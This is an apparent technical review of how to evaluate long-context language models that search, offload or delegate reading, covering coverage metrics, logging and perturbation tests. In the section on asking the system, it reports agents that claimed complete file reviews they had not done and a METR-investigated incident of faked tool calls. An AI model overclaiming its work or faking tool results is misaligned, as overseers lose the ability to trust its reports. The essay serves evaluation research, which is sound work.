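|---|---|---|
| Number of sub-calls | Grows with the conversation | Zero, or a small fixed number |
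| How the system finds matching requests | From the replies of sub-calls | By comparing strings or using a regex |
| Coverage | High, or at least all the requests | Close to zero |
| Typical error | A sub-call misses a request or adds one | The code splits the text wrongly or picks the wrong number |

An exact copy of the right reply would not show whether the system used sub-calls or a string program, since code can copy text from the variable in both cases. Scores at each length would help. If a sub-call handles a 10,000-token piece correctly 99 per cent of the time, the chance that all six pieces of a 60,000-token conversation are right is 94 per cent, but the chance for all 100 pieces of a million-token conversation is only 37 per cent. A string program's scores should not decline in this way.

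Zhang and colleagues report the scores and settings for this experiment, but the runs they describe step by step come from GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder, not from the trained models. A string program seems the more likely explanation, because such a program suits MRCR so well and because models in their later study learned compact programs for GraphWalks. This is only an inference, but traces from before and after training could test it. They could also show whether the model learned a new method or just stopped making errors with an old one.

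What training teaches the small model affects how to interpret the paper's comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has a 1-million-token context window, on the same long conversations. If the small model writes programs that copy strings, the test compares a program's copying with a large model's recall, and the result would be weak evidence of which model reads better.

Other people's models will raise the same question, because the library *Recursive Language Models (RLMs)* now includes software for reinforcement learning, with OOLONG as its worked example. On OOLONG's comparison questions, a model could often earn the reward by checking only a sample of the text or by applying keyword rules.

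### Training a model to search

*GrepSeek*, first released in May 2026, trains small models to search 21 million Wikipedia passages with shell commands. Its developers began with 10,000 example runs on questions from the Natural Questions and HotpotQA datasets. A larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, produced these runs, acting both as a tutor with access to the right answer and as a planner without it.

To answer the question "Where was the engineer who fitted the Tarrow Point lamp born?", the tutor works backwards from the known answer, Leith. It first looks for a document that gives the engineer's birthplace, but it may not use "Leith" as a search term. It then looks for the engineer's name in the document about the lamp, which it must find without searching for that name. The developers reverse the finished chain so that it runs from lamp to engineer to birthplace. The planner drafts the reasoning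 for each step from what it has seen so far, and the tutor edits the draft to fit the verified command.

The runs then go through two filters. The first keeps only runs in which the planner's final answer shares at least one word with the correct answer. In the second, the tutor rejects runs that use facts before the search has revealed them. This second filter checks how the planner reached its answer, which Zhang and colleagues' filter hardly does.

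After the model has imitated these examples, it goes through 200 steps of reinforcement learning. The reward is the F1 overlap between the words of its answer and those of the correct answer, or zero if the run breaks the required format. The model makes five attempts at each question, and the training method scores each attempt against the others:

*A* = (*R* − *μ*) / (*σ* + *ε*)

Here *R* is the attempt's reward, *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the five rewards, and *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the model finds the answer in a document in one attempt and remembers it in another, both attempts earn the same reward and the same *A*. If all five attempts are right, every *A* is zero, so the formula does not favor any of the methods used.

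The strongest baseline was Search-R1, which uses the same kind of reinforcement learning but sends queries to a retriever. The table compares the versions built on Qwen3.5-9B, with Search-R1 using its best retriever overall. Scores are F1 percentages, except for BrowseComp-Plus, where they are the percentage of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Used in training | Search-R1 | GrepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
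| Natural Questions | Yes | 50.7 | 52.2 |
| HotpotQA | Yes | 55.9 | 62.3 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | No | 43.0 | 51.8 |
| MuSiQue | No | 28.8 | 30.1 |
| TriviaQA | No | 76.9 | 76.7 |
| PopQA | No | 51.0 | 48.6 |
| Bamboogle | No | 69.9 | 62.1 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | No | 19.4 | 34.2 |
| Average | | 49.5 | 52.3 |

Transfer to new question sets was mixed. GrepSeek and Search-R1 both average 53.9 across the five unseen sets that use the same Wikipedia passages. GrepSeek has a clear advantage on BrowseComp-Plus, which has a different collection and harder questions. It scored 34.2 there, though Search-R1 halved the gap by reaching 26.6 with a keyword-based retriever. The base model scored only 0.4 per cent on BrowseComp-Plus without search, so remembered answers can't explain GrepSeek's score, which is good evidence that training improved search.

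The developers found that the model's basic habits came from the example runs and hardly changed afterwards. It searched for fixed strings and limited the output, and in 70 per cent of its commands it passed the results of one search through another. Reinforcement learning reduced the average number of commands per run from 3.06 to 2.56, doubled the number of lines each search returned from about five to ten, and increased the number of tokens used for reasoning by about half. Without the example runs, reinforcement learning led to very broad searches and then collapsed.

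They interpret the shorter runs as more efficient searching, and the longer results support this. But fewer commands could also mean that the model relied more on memory. The base model scored 27 to 28 per cent on the two training sets without searching, so answering from memory can earn some reward. The check for facts used too early applied to the example runs, not to reinforcement learning. Running it on traces from before and after that stage would show whether the model used facts too early more often afterward.

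### Training a model to delegate reading

Sandlund (2026), in *Trained Agentic Context Management*, removed search altogether. Agents in this October 2026 system have only two tools: one reads a chosen range of tokens, and the other starts a copy of the agent with a written task. Without grep or a REPL, they cannot run a string program. In the tests, each agent has a context limit of 8,000 tokens, so a long document needs many agents.

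Untrained models used these tools poorly. Some tried to read everything in one context, and others passed the original question along unchanged. Claude Opus 4.6 delegated so much that a set of 100 questions cost $300, and it still counted too many items.

Sandlund trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, on synthetic demonstrations of two main strategies. For questions where order doesn't matter, each agent halves its range and gives each half to a subagent, until the pieces are small enough to read. Each subagent then returns its result to the agent that called it. For questions where order matters, each agent reads one slice, updates a running result and hands the rest of the document to the next agent. An agent also reads past the end of its range to finish the last item, which would keep an entry whole where a fixed cut would split it.

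This stage had no reward because the model imitated correct steps. The training documents had 4,000 to 14,000 tokens, and the tests went up to 320,000. OOLONG-synth, the part of OOLONG built from labelled datasets, had 30 questions per length, and RULER had 65. The baseline was GPT-5.4 with the full input. Scores are percentages.

| Test and system | 10,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 | 160,000 | 320,000 |
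|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOLONG-synth, GPT-5.4 | 71.8 | 60.0 | 53.9 | 55.6 | 47.9 |
| OOLONG-synth, trained agents | 60.6 | 53.5 | 56.1 | 46.4 | 47.0 |
| RULER, GPT-5.4 | 95.4 | 95.4 | 95.4 | 92.9 | 95.4 |
| RULER, trained agents | 94.9 | 92.9 | 88.5 | 86.8 | 85.8 |

Sandlund concludes that the small model matches GPT-5.4 on OOLONG-synth above 40,000 tokens. The scores are compatible with that, but each length has only 30 questions, so a 10-point difference could easily be chance. The untrained Qwen model ran only with full input, up to 40,000 tokens, so the effect of training can't be separated from the effect of the harness.

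The training transfers more to longer documents and new text than to new kinds of task. Sandlund did not train on the test questions, but the training set includes 880 problems in which agents label items from real datasets and count the labels, much as in OOLONG. It also includes needle searches and word-frequency questions like those in RULER.

The trained agents' scores on RULER's variable-tracking task suggest that they read the document in pieces rather than using a string program. They found every needle at every length, but on variable tracking, where each agent hands a running result to the next, their score fell from 100 per cent at 40,000 tokens to 64 per cent at 320,000. Reading in pieces should produce such a decline because each handoff adds a chance of error, whereas a string program should not. If each agent reads about 6,000 tokens, the longest document takes about 53 agents,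 and an error rate of less than 1 per cent per agent would explain the fall. This estimate is rough because there were only five questions per length.

The score for finding the most common words fell much further, from 100 per cent at 10,000 tokens to 18 per cent at 320,000. Sandlund attributes this to a strategy that discards information. The training examples for word counts taught agents to pass on shortened tallies that leave out the rarer words. This shortcut works on short documents, but in a long document filler makes the common words rare within each piece, so an agent may drop the words that are most common overall.

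Sandlund followed the demonstrations with reinforcement learning in which a model judged the subagents' work, an approach taken from *Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi and colleagues, 2026). Even with this reward for intermediate steps, the agents replaced the demonstrated strategies with simpler ones, and overall performance fell. Sandlund suggests comparing subagents' attempts in groups to make the reward less noisy, but lacked the computing power to test this.

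## How can an evaluator detect a shortcut?

An evaluator can find out how a system got its answers by reading the logs of its runs, which show what text reached a model. The evaluator can also change something, such as the tools or the wording of the evidence, and repeat the test to see whether the answers change.

### Asking the system

It would be easier to ask the system how it did the task. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) compared agents' accounts of their work with the logs. They gave twelve models file-review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service, and asked the agents to explain how they had scoped the review. Each model's context window was large enough to hold all the files for a task.

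In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In its final report, it claimed a complete review in 409 of those runs and didn't mention the gap in another 213, so 80.4 per cent of the reports on incomplete reviews were misleading. The rate may be lower on other work, because Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to demand thoroughness and found that simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour.

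Agents can also cite less than they read, so an evaluator can't use their citations in place of a log of what they opened. In *VulContextBench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), seven models had to decide whether a code change introduced a security flaw and cite the lines that supported their conclusion. Qwen3-Coder-Next opened 86.3 per cent of the lines that the researchers had marked as evidence but cited only 12.9 per cent. GPT-5.5 opened 73 per cent and cited 36 per cent.

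The harness should write the log somewhere the agent can't edit it. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, into an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

### What to log

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) defines log analysis as the systematic tracking and analysis of an agent's inputs, execution and outputs during a benchmark. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) advises researchers to first decide what they want to learn, such as whether an agent can solve a task or whether the evaluation worked as intended. Looking for shortcuts serves the second purpose, and for a test with offloaded text it requires at least four kinds of record.

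| Record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Each search pattern | Names or facts that the model supplied from memory |
| Each span of text printed | What the root model read |
| Each span sent to a sub-call | What other models read, and what they were asked about it |
| The code that formed the answer | Whether the answer came from models' replies, a word count or a sample |

An evaluator needs the code that formed the answer, which is easy to overlook, to tell whether a run used the replies from its sub-calls. Suppose the task is to count the overrulings in several years of harbour minutes. Two runs could both send every year to sub-calls, but one could then count the overrulings in the replies while the other discarded the replies and returned `context.count("overruled")`.

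A span is a stretch of the original text with a start and an end position. These positions are obvious when code prints `context[5000:9000]`, but not when it prints lines from a shuffled list. Smyth and colleagues solved a similar problem by looking in tool output for lines that occur in only one file, which identify the file they came from. They also had to collect the subagents' records separately, because some command-line tools store them apart from the main agent's. Without those records, a system that delegates all its reading would seem to have read almost nothing.

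The log should contain what the model received after any truncation, not the code's full output. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) studies how much individual documents help a search agent. It similarly uses the logged list of documents shown to the agent instead of rebuilding the list from the search rankings, because its harness never shows a document twice.

The log should also include the grader's input and decision, as *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* recommends. These records can reveal failures unrelated to reading, such as the formatting errors that caused DeepSeek's score of zero on OOLONG in *Think, But Don't Overthink*.

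### Calculating coverage

Coverage counts each piece of text that entered a model call only once, however many calls received it. If *S*₁ to *Sₘ* are the logged spans and *L* is the length of the input, then

coverage = |*S*₁ ∪ *S*₂ ∪ … ∪ *Sₘ*| / *L*

The symbol ∪ means that overlapping spans are merged before measuring. A short function can do this from a list of start and end positions:

```
def coverage(spans, length):
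    seen, last = 0, 0
    for start, end in sorted(spans):
        seen += max(0, end - max(start, last))
        last = max(last, end)
    return seen / length
```

Suppose an RLM looks for the year of the Tarrow Point lamp in the 500,000 tokens of harbour minutes:

1. A regex search prints five lines of 40 tokens each, including the entry from 1934. The other four lines come from other years.
2. The root model prints 600 tokens around the 1934 entry, which include the entry itself.
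3. The code sends all the minutes for 1934 to a sub-call for confirmation. They have 6,250 tokens and include the 600 already printed.

The three spans or groups of spans add up to 7,050 tokens, but 640 of those are repeats. Merging the spans leaves the 6,250 tokens for 1934 and the 160 tokens in the other four lines, so coverage is 6,410/500,000, or 1.3 per cent. The root model's own coverage is 760/500,000, or 0.15 per cent. Reporting both figures shows how much of the reading the system delegated.

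The regex search scanned all 500,000 tokens, but only the lines it printed count towards coverage. If another entry calls the same lamp "the light on the headland", the search misses it and no model gets a chance to recognise it. If scanned text counted, a single grep command would give 100 per cent coverage, and we could no longer use coverage to distinguish searching from reading.

A search does give the model some information about the unread text, namely that no other line contains "Tarrow Point". An evaluator could therefore separately report the share of the text that programs scanned. *Read Less, Solve More* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes the text a tool processes from the text it shows a model. In its example, a tool adds up a column across an entire table but shows the model only the total. The paper uses "coverage" differently, for the parts of a request that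 have supporting evidence.

### A rough estimate from LOONG

Published papers rarely include enough of the log to calculate coverage, but token counts can give a rough estimate. For LOONG, Belcak and colleagues report that GPT 5.6 Sol took in 272.0 million input tokens over 1,600 questions with full input, or 170,000 per question. With search and a context limit of 32,000 tokens, it took in 23.5 million new tokens, or about 14,700 per question. It scored higher on average than with full input while taking in 9 per cent as many tokens.

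Besides document text, these 14,700 tokens include the instructions, the question, the list of files and probably some of the model's own commands, which return as input on the next turn. The model may also have reread passages after compaction, which would count them twice. Compaction was rare, with a median of zero per question, but one question needed it 16 times. The extra text and any rereading inflate the estimate, so probably less than 9 per cent of all the document text reached the model.

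The runs also used 69.7 million cached tokens, which don't add to coverage because the model had already received them. An evaluator who counted them would overestimate coverage at 34 per cent instead of 9.

Another problem is that 9 per cent is a ratio of totals, so long documents dominate it. Suppose the model reads all 20,000 tokens of documents for one question and 10,000 of 320,000 tokens for another. It has read 30,000 of 340,000 tokens, or 9 per cent of the total, but its average coverage per question is 52 per cent. The full-input total is also uncertain, since it is the same for both models.

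The table gives the same estimate for three benchmarks. Each estimate is the number of new input tokens with search divided by the number of input tokens with full input. LOONG and AA-LCR use the 32,000-token limit, and Counting-Stars uses the 16,000-token limit.

| Benchmark | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT 5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| LOONG | 20% | 9% |
| AA-LCR | 26% | 10% |
| Counting-Stars | 17% | 8% |

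Opus 4.5 took in at least twice as much new text as GPT 5.6 Sol on every benchmark. Some of this difference may come from how the two providers count cached tokens. But the benchmark alone clearly doesn't determine coverage, so an evaluator has to measure it for each system.

### Conversation length and document length

Belcak and colleagues also plot the length of Opus 4.5's conversations against the length of the documents, for LongBench v2 and LOONG. If a run used compaction, they count the total length of all its conversations. Most conversations stay within a similar range of length even as the documents become many times longer, though some are much longer than the rest.

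Coverage must therefore fall as documents grow. A 30,000-token conversation can hold at most half of a 60,000-token document, but only 5 per cent of a 600,000-token one. The actual share is lower, because the conversation also contains instructions and commands.

Belcak and colleagues read the plots as evidence that these tasks require little information, however long the input. This is plausible for many of the questions, but the plots don't show accuracy. Opus 4.5 got almost a third of the LongBench v2 questions wrong, and some of the short conversations on long documents may be runs that stopped too early. Separate plots for right and wrong answers would help check this. If the right answers also stay in a flat band, the tasks probably do need little reading.

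### What counts as enough coverage

Low coverage is normal when a few passages contain the answer. Liu and colleagues found that the marked evidence made up a median of 3.17 per cent of the source text for each question in LooGLE, a long-document benchmark, and about 5.8 per cent for the questions they analysed in Qasper, another document benchmark. They note that finding and checking the evidence can require more reading than that. Coverage of 9 per cent on LOONG therefore does not indicate a fault. On an exact count in OOLONG, the same coverage would mean that models had left more than 90 per cent of the text unread, and a right answer would have to come from keyword rules, an estimate or luck.

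An evaluator who knows which lines hold the evidence can run a more precise test by checking whether all of those lines reached a model. Smyth and colleagues planted defects in their files and listed the lines needed to identify each one. When all of those lines had entered an agent's context, the final report mentioned the defect 83.2 per cent of the time, compared with 1.8 per cent otherwise. If a system regularly answers correctly without receiving the evidence, the evaluator should check whether it is relying on memory, guessing or clues in the question.

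The same result shows that an agent can have text in context without understanding it. Agents failed to report 16.8 per cent of the defects whose evidence they had received. Some may have noticed a defect and thought it too minor to mention, but the user would not learn of it either way. Runs that opened every file missed 32.4 per cent of the defects. This figure is higher partly because of unread lines, since Smyth and colleagues counted a file as opened if the agent saw any line unique to it. In 17.8 per cent of those runs, the agent had read less than half of the lines.

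### Seven runs on one question

A log can show that the 1934 entry reached the model, but not that the answer depended on it. To find out, an evaluator can change the text or the tools and run the question again. The test item is the question "In what year did Tarrow Point get its new lamp?" The minutes contain five lines that mention Tarrow Point, including these two:

- 1931: "Resolved, that a new lamp be fitted at Tarrow Point next year."
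- 1934: "The engineer reports that he has fitted the new lamp at Tarrow Point."

The table shows what each run changes and what to look for.

| Run | Change | Correct answer | Result that suggests a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question without text | The model gets no minutes | Unknown | 1934 |
| Keyword script | A fixed program answers without a model | 1934 | 1934 |
| Paraphrased evidence | The 1934 entry becomes "The engineer has renewed the light out at Tarrow" | 1934 | 1931 or 1932 |
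| Deleted evidence | The evaluator removes the 1934 entry | The minutes don't say | 1934, 1931 or 1932 |
| Altered fact | The entry moves from 1934 to 1937 | 1937 | 1934 |
| Added decoys | Forty new lines describe lamps for Tarrow Point that the board priced, postponed or refused | 1934 | The year of a decoy |
| Search disabled | The system can only read the minutes in order | 1934 | A wrong answer, if the system was right with search |

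An evaluator should also test the changed text in the full-input condition, if it fits in the window. If the model fails there too, the change may have made the question harder. If it fails only when it searches, the search is the likely cause.

An evaluator can give the model the questions without the text. A model can't know the history of an invented harbour, and a random guess among eighty years would be right about 1 per cent of the time. The test is more useful for real documents, which the model may have seen in training. *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B only the questions from its benchmark, and both failed. This is good evidence for those two models, but a larger one may remember more. GrepSeek's developers ran a similar check on BrowseComp-Plus in 2026.

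A related test withholds just the key evidence. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to identify the flaw in each of their 111 security cases. The model succeeded in 27.0 per cent of attempts when it saw only the code change, and in 75.1 per cent when it also saw the marked evidence. A system could therefore solve about a quarter of these cases without reading the rest of the code.

*LongSocialBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about online discussions, tests for several such clues by shortening the input, shuffling the comments, and removing the answer options so that models have to write their own answers. The paper concludes that the options, the question wording and the topic are not enough to solve the benchmark.

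A keyword script uses no model. It picks the line that shares the most words with the question and returns that line's year. The 1931 line shares "Tarrow", "Point", "new", "lamp" and "year", while the 1934 line shares only the first four, so the script wrongly answers 1931. This is a good sign for the item, because a system has to distinguish a plan from a completed job to answer correctly.

If the script answered most of a benchmark's questions correctly, a high score would be weak evidence that a model had read the text. The script needs little compute, so an evaluator could run it on every question before testing any model. This check is a proposal, since nobody appears to have published such a baseline for a long-context benchmark.

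One proposed test is to reword the evidence in an existing benchmark and compare a searching system's scores before and after. If the evaluator rewords the 1934 entry to omit the exact phrase "Tarrow Point", a search for that phrase no longer finds the entry but still finds the 1931 resolution. A system that relies on the phrase may then answer 1931 or 1932. A more careful system would also search for "Tarrow" or read on from the resolution. NoLiMa, published in 2025, avoids shared wording between question and evidence from the outset.

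If the evaluator deletes the 1934 entry, the system should answer that the year isn't in the minutes. If it still answers 1934, it used something else, such as memory or a later entry that repeats the date. If it answers 1932, it probably relied on the 1931 resolution without evidence that the board carried it out on time.

Smyth and colleagues used deletion to check their planted defects. A model given only the relevant files reported a defect when it was present and stopped reporting it once they removed it. Using deletion to find shortcuts on a long-context benchmark with offloaded text is a proposal.

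**Altered fact.** The evaluator changes a date in the text from 1934 to 1937, along with any other entry that gives the old date, so that the text doesn't contradict itself. If the system follows the text, its answer should change to 1937. *Search From the Start* (2026) applies this test to 1,000 facts from a model's training documents, for example by changing Albert Einstein's birth year from 1879 to 1889. A model trained to use search followed the edited evidence more readily than the comparison model, but it did worse when given no evidence.

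A lower score on altered facts doesn't prove that the model was recalling the original answers, because familiar names and facts may also make the reasoning easier. *MemoReason* (2026) found that models did significantly worse on reasoning questions when the setting was fictitious instead of factual, but its tests suggest that direct recall is not the main way memory biases recent models.

**Added decoys** contain the right words but the wrong events. They can push the 1934 entry out of view if the harness shows only the first thirty matches. An evaluator can check the log to see whether the model received that entry and chose another line, or never received it.

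Liu used this test in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026), with the full text in the model's context window. Sen and colleagues ran a milder version in which they gradually added unrelated chat history.

An evaluator can rerun the benchmark with search disabled, removing grep and similar commands as well as code that can search strings. If the score falls sharply, the original result depended on search. Sandlund (2026) used agents that can only read ranges of text and delegate, but didn't compare them with the same agents using search.

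Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of CodeAct, one with a keyword retriever and one with sub-calls instead. With GPT-5, the retriever version scored 51.0 per cent on BrowseComp-Plus and the sub-call version scored zero. On OOLONG, the retriever version scored 38.0 and the sub-call version scored 40.0. These results fit the view that search matters much more on BrowseComp-Plus than on OOLONG. However, the sub-call version scored zero because the documents didn't fit in its context window, and the two versions differ in sub-calls as well as search.

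### Separating finding from using

When a system fails one of these runs, it may have missed the evidence or misused it. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) describes a way to find out which. Its agents search a collection under four conditions, with or without a misleading hint:

1. The agent searches normally.
2. The researchers put the page with the answer at the top of the first search results, but the agent still has to open it.
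3. The researchers give the agent a decisive passage at the start.
4. They give it a neutral passage instead.

For the harbour item, an evaluator could put the 1934 entry in the opening message. If a system that failed on the decoys now answers 1934, it probably had trouble finding the entry. If it still chooses a decoy, it has trouble interpreting the evidence. The comparison is imperfect because a passage in the opening message may get more attention than the same passage in a list of search results.

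### Allowing for chance

A system may give a different answer on a second run even when nothing has changed. *Bridge Evidence* reduces this variation by turning off random sampling and using identical hardware, but reports that the model still isn't perfectly deterministic. An evaluator should therefore repeat both the original run and the changed one, and apply each change to many questions.

On 100 questions, for example, a fall in accuracy from 90 to 80 per cent is barely large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it. Because both runs use the same questions, the evaluator should also report how many answers changed from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right.

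## Should search be allowed, and how can a test control for it?

An evaluator who finds that a system searched still has to decide whether the test should allow it. People who build search systems see searching as the sensible way to handle a long text. But a test that allows it may reveal little about what a model can do with text already in its context window. Evaluators can also run the test with and without search and report both scores.

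### The case for allowing search

Belcak and colleagues write that they have found "no evidence of existence of inherently long-context tasks". Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Any task with a long input can become a task with many steps, if the harness stores the text in a file and gives the model a tool for reading parts of it.
2. A task with many steps doesn't require the model to keep its whole history in context, because compaction can carry forward what the remaining steps need.
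3. A long input is therefore no proof that a task needs a long context.

If they are right, a benchmark that forbids search measures an ability users don't need. It also rewards developers for enlarging context windows, which are expensive to run. Prime Intellect is also enthusiastic about offloading and calls the RLM the "simplest, most flexible method" for managing a model's context.

Belcak and colleagues also appeal to Alan Turing's account of computation, in which a machine can compute anything computable while taking in only a limited amount of input at a time. This supports short contexts but not search, because Turing's machine can still go over its whole tape, just as a model with a small window could read every line of a text in portions. None of their seven long-input benchmarks requires a model to interpret nearly every line, as OOLONG does, so their results can't show that search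 is enough for such tasks.

They concede that their evidence "does not rule out the existence of tasks for which long context is beneficial", and some of their own results suggest that such tasks exist. On FRAMES, a set of 824 questions that each need facts from several Wikipedia articles, compaction lowered accuracy in all eight comparisons, by 1.3 to 3.7 points. These losses are small, and each model's four comparisons share one baseline, so a baseline that scored high by chance could explain part of the pattern. Some open models lost far more. Qwen 3 Coder Next solved 53.0 per cent of the software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified with its full history, but only 3.6 per cent with a limit of 16,000 tokens. These losses come from compaction, not search, but a search system with a small context window may need both.

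### The case for withholding search

A search needs a search term, and some questions don't suggest one. Suppose an auditor gives a model the harbour minutes and asks only whether anything looks wrong. In 1951, the harbour master reports that the north channel has a bed of bare rock and never silts up, but in 1956 the board pays a contractor to clear silt from it. The auditor's question gives no reason to search for "silt", but a model that reads both entries might notice the contradiction. Smyth and colleagues' experiment with planted defects supports this, since agents rarely reported a defect unless all the relevant lines had entered their context.

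Reading in small portions may fail too. The 1951 remark looks harmless until 1956, so a model's notes would probably leave it out. A system limited to 16,000 tokens could still compare everything with everything. It would cut the 500,000 tokens into 63 pieces of about 8,000 and put each pair of pieces into its own call. That takes

63 × 62 / 2 = 1,953 calls

and about 31 million tokens, or 62 times the length of the minutes. Turing's argument shows that such a method is possible, not that it is affordable. A model with a large enough window needs only one call, though it may still miss the contradiction, and an evaluator can find that out only with a full-input test.

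Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025) come close to defending tests of this kind in *Oolong*. They acknowledge that a program could solve the synthetic part of their benchmark by having a model label each line and adding up the labels. They reply that the same approach would solve needle tests, and that "asking questions on a large block of context represents a realistic use scenario". People upload whole files and ask about them, and rarely divide up the task for the model.

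This is a good reason to give the system the question without splitting it up, but not a reason to forbid search. A product's own software may search an uploaded file, and a realistic test would then include that search. Bertsch and colleagues don't say that evaluators must withhold search, and they tested an agent that searches themselves.

A better reason to withhold search is to isolate one ability. *LongCoT* presents 2,500 problems designed to "isolate and directly measure" long reasoning. Their inputs are short, but their solutions take tens to hundreds of thousands of tokens. A program that solves such a problem undermines the aim of measuring long reasoning, just as a grep command undermines a test of how well a model uses a long context.

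### Reporting both scores

*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) gives a reason to keep the two kinds of score separate. An agent's context contains tool results and the agent's own earlier decisions as well as documents, so a score on an ordinary long-context benchmark "does not directly reflect model behavior under agentic interaction". It would be a mistake to substitute either score for the other, though the paper doesn't propose a reporting rule.

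An experiment with search on OOLONG shows why both are useful. OOLONG-real, the other part of the benchmark, asks about dice rolls and spells in transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which people play Dungeons & Dragons. Bertsch and colleagues tested GPT-5 both with the full transcript in its context window and as an agent that could search for individual utterances and run code. The agent scored 16.15 points lower on one transcript and 17.67 points lower on two. It had at most five steps and a retriever that matches words, so a stronger agent might close the gap. Still, the large gains from search on BrowseComp-Plus alone would have suggested the opposite result.

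Reporting both scores is the best supported of these options, because claims about a model and claims about a system need different evidence. However, it costs more to run, and anyone ranking models by one number on a leaderboard has to choose which score to use.

### Four tool conditions

An evaluator can go further and separate reading, searching and delegating. Four conditions are enough for most purposes.

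| Condition | What the system can do | What a good score supports | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full input only | Read the whole text in one call, without tools | The model can use a context of this length | The text has to fit in the window |
| Sequential reading | Read fixed portions in order and keep notes | The system can take in a long text piece by piece | Notes lose detail |
| Search without sub-calls | Run code and read what it prints | The system can find what it needs | The model can still print and read large parts of the text |
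| Full tools | Search, run code and make sub-calls | The system can do the task somehow | Only the logs show how |

To make a model read sequentially, an evaluator could adapt the `doc-read` command from Belcak and colleagues' harness. The evaluator would have to remove the rest of the command line, including grep, and stop the model from jumping ahead.

The evaluator also has to decide when to reveal the question. Yang and colleagues tested both orders on AMA-Bench. In one, the agent knows the question and searches stored records for the answer. In the other, it goes through the records before it gets the questions, then has to find the answers in its remaining context or a searchable log. Revealing the question last, with no searchable log, is the stricter test of whether a model notices things nobody asked it to look for, but it also penalises the model for forgetting details it had no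 reason to keep.

The order affects the cost as well. Suppose an evaluator asks 100 questions about forty years of the minutes, or 250,000 tokens, at the published GPT 5.6 Sol prices of $4 per million new input tokens and $0.40 per million cached ones. These are the approximate input costs:

| Condition | Input cost of 100 questions |
|---|---|
| Full input, question first | $100 |
| Full input, question last, with caching | $11 |
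| Sequential reading, question first | $100 |
| Sequential reading, question last | $1, plus the cost of rereading the notes |

Bertsch and colleagues save money by putting the question after the text and using each text for 25 questions, so the provider can reuse its processing of the text. But one unusual text affects 25 answers, which makes the score less certain than it would be if each question had its own text.

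Running 100 questions with search would cost about $16, including output, if each question cost as much as in GPT 5.6 Sol's LOONG runs with a 32,000-token limit. With full tools, a system that sends the whole text to sub-calls for every question would spend about $100 on input, while one that only searches would spend far less.

### The same model, output and budget

These comparisons work only if the conditions differ only in their tools, so the same model should answer the main call and the sub-calls. In Zhang and colleagues' GPT-5 experiments, the smaller GPT-5-mini answered the sub-calls, so adding sub-calls also brought in a different model.

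Output limits can distort a full-input score. At 256,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro returned no answer to 64.0 per cent of the questions in OOLONG-synth, the synthetic part of Bertsch and colleagues' benchmark, because it had used up its output limit on reasoning. The text filled only a quarter of its context window. Gemini 3 Pro returned no answer to 45 per cent of the questions at the same length. Missing answers score zero, just like wrong ones, but they aren't evidence that the model misread the text.

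Some models also refuse to attempt the task. According to Bertsch and colleagues, GPT-5.2 does very well on OpenAI's version of MRCR but much worse than GPT-5 on OOLONG-synth. At 256,000 tokens, the two models compared as follows.

| Model | Questions attempted | Right answers among those attempted | Right answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 44.5% | about 37% |
| GPT-5.2 | 32% | 52.8% | about 17% |

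GPT-5.2 was more accurate on the questions it answered, but those may have been the easier ones. A results table should therefore give the share of unanswered questions separately.

An equal limit doesn't guarantee equal effort. On LOONG, both models Belcak and colleagues tested wrote many times more with search than with full input. An evaluator could have the full-input model answer repeatedly and take its most common answer, until both conditions use the same amount of compute. This might not help much on long texts. When Bertsch and colleagues tested GPT-5-nano on OOLONG-synth, high reasoning effort beat low effort on shorter texts but made little difference beyond 64,000 tokens.

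Within each condition, every system should also have the same tools. When Yang and colleagues compared ways of managing an agent's history on stored records, they gave every agent the same search tool, so no agent could score higher because it had a better way to search.

### Bans in the prompt

An evaluator who wants to allow code but forbid one use of it, such as counting keywords, can simply add a ban to the prompt, but models don't always follow such instructions. In the run about the stew festival, GPT-5 ignored Zhang and colleagues' instruction to look through the entire context. Their ban on solver code for LongCoT-mini also had a loophole, since it allowed programs to check answers, and a program can do a brute-force search by checking every possible answer.

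Instructions can also discourage reading. Belcak and colleagues told their agents "Do NOT try to dump the whole document", so the low coverage in their runs partly reflects the prompt. Agents with the same tools but no such instruction might read more.

Removing a tool is safer than forbidding it, but search is difficult to remove when the system can write code. Python can search text without grep, for example with `"lamp" in line`. If the evaluator wants to allow code but not keyword counts, someone has to check the logs.

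A model can do the first pass. To study DeepSeek-R1's failures, Bertsch and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Luna read 2,400 recorded reasoning traces and mark whether each showed certain behaviours. On a small sample, human readers agreed with its labels 85 to 96 per cent of the time. That is good enough to find suspicious runs, but not to condemn them. Suppose that 5 per cent of runs break a ban and that the model judges 90 per cent of all runs correctly. It will flag

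0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 14 per cent

of the runs, and about two-thirds of those will have done nothing wrong. A person should therefore read every flagged run before the evaluator counts it as a violation.

The evaluator then has to decide what to do with runs that break the rules. Suppose 40 of 100 runs break a ban on keyword counting, and 36 of those give the right answer. Of the 60 runs that obey the ban, 30 are right.

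| Treatment of the 40 runs | Score |
|---|---|
| Score them like any other run | 66% |
| Leave them out | 50% |
| Count them as failures | 30% |

Leaving out the questions that a model answers by counting keywords changes the mix of questions. If the model counts keywords mainly where the wording is uniform, the remaining questions will be harder than average.

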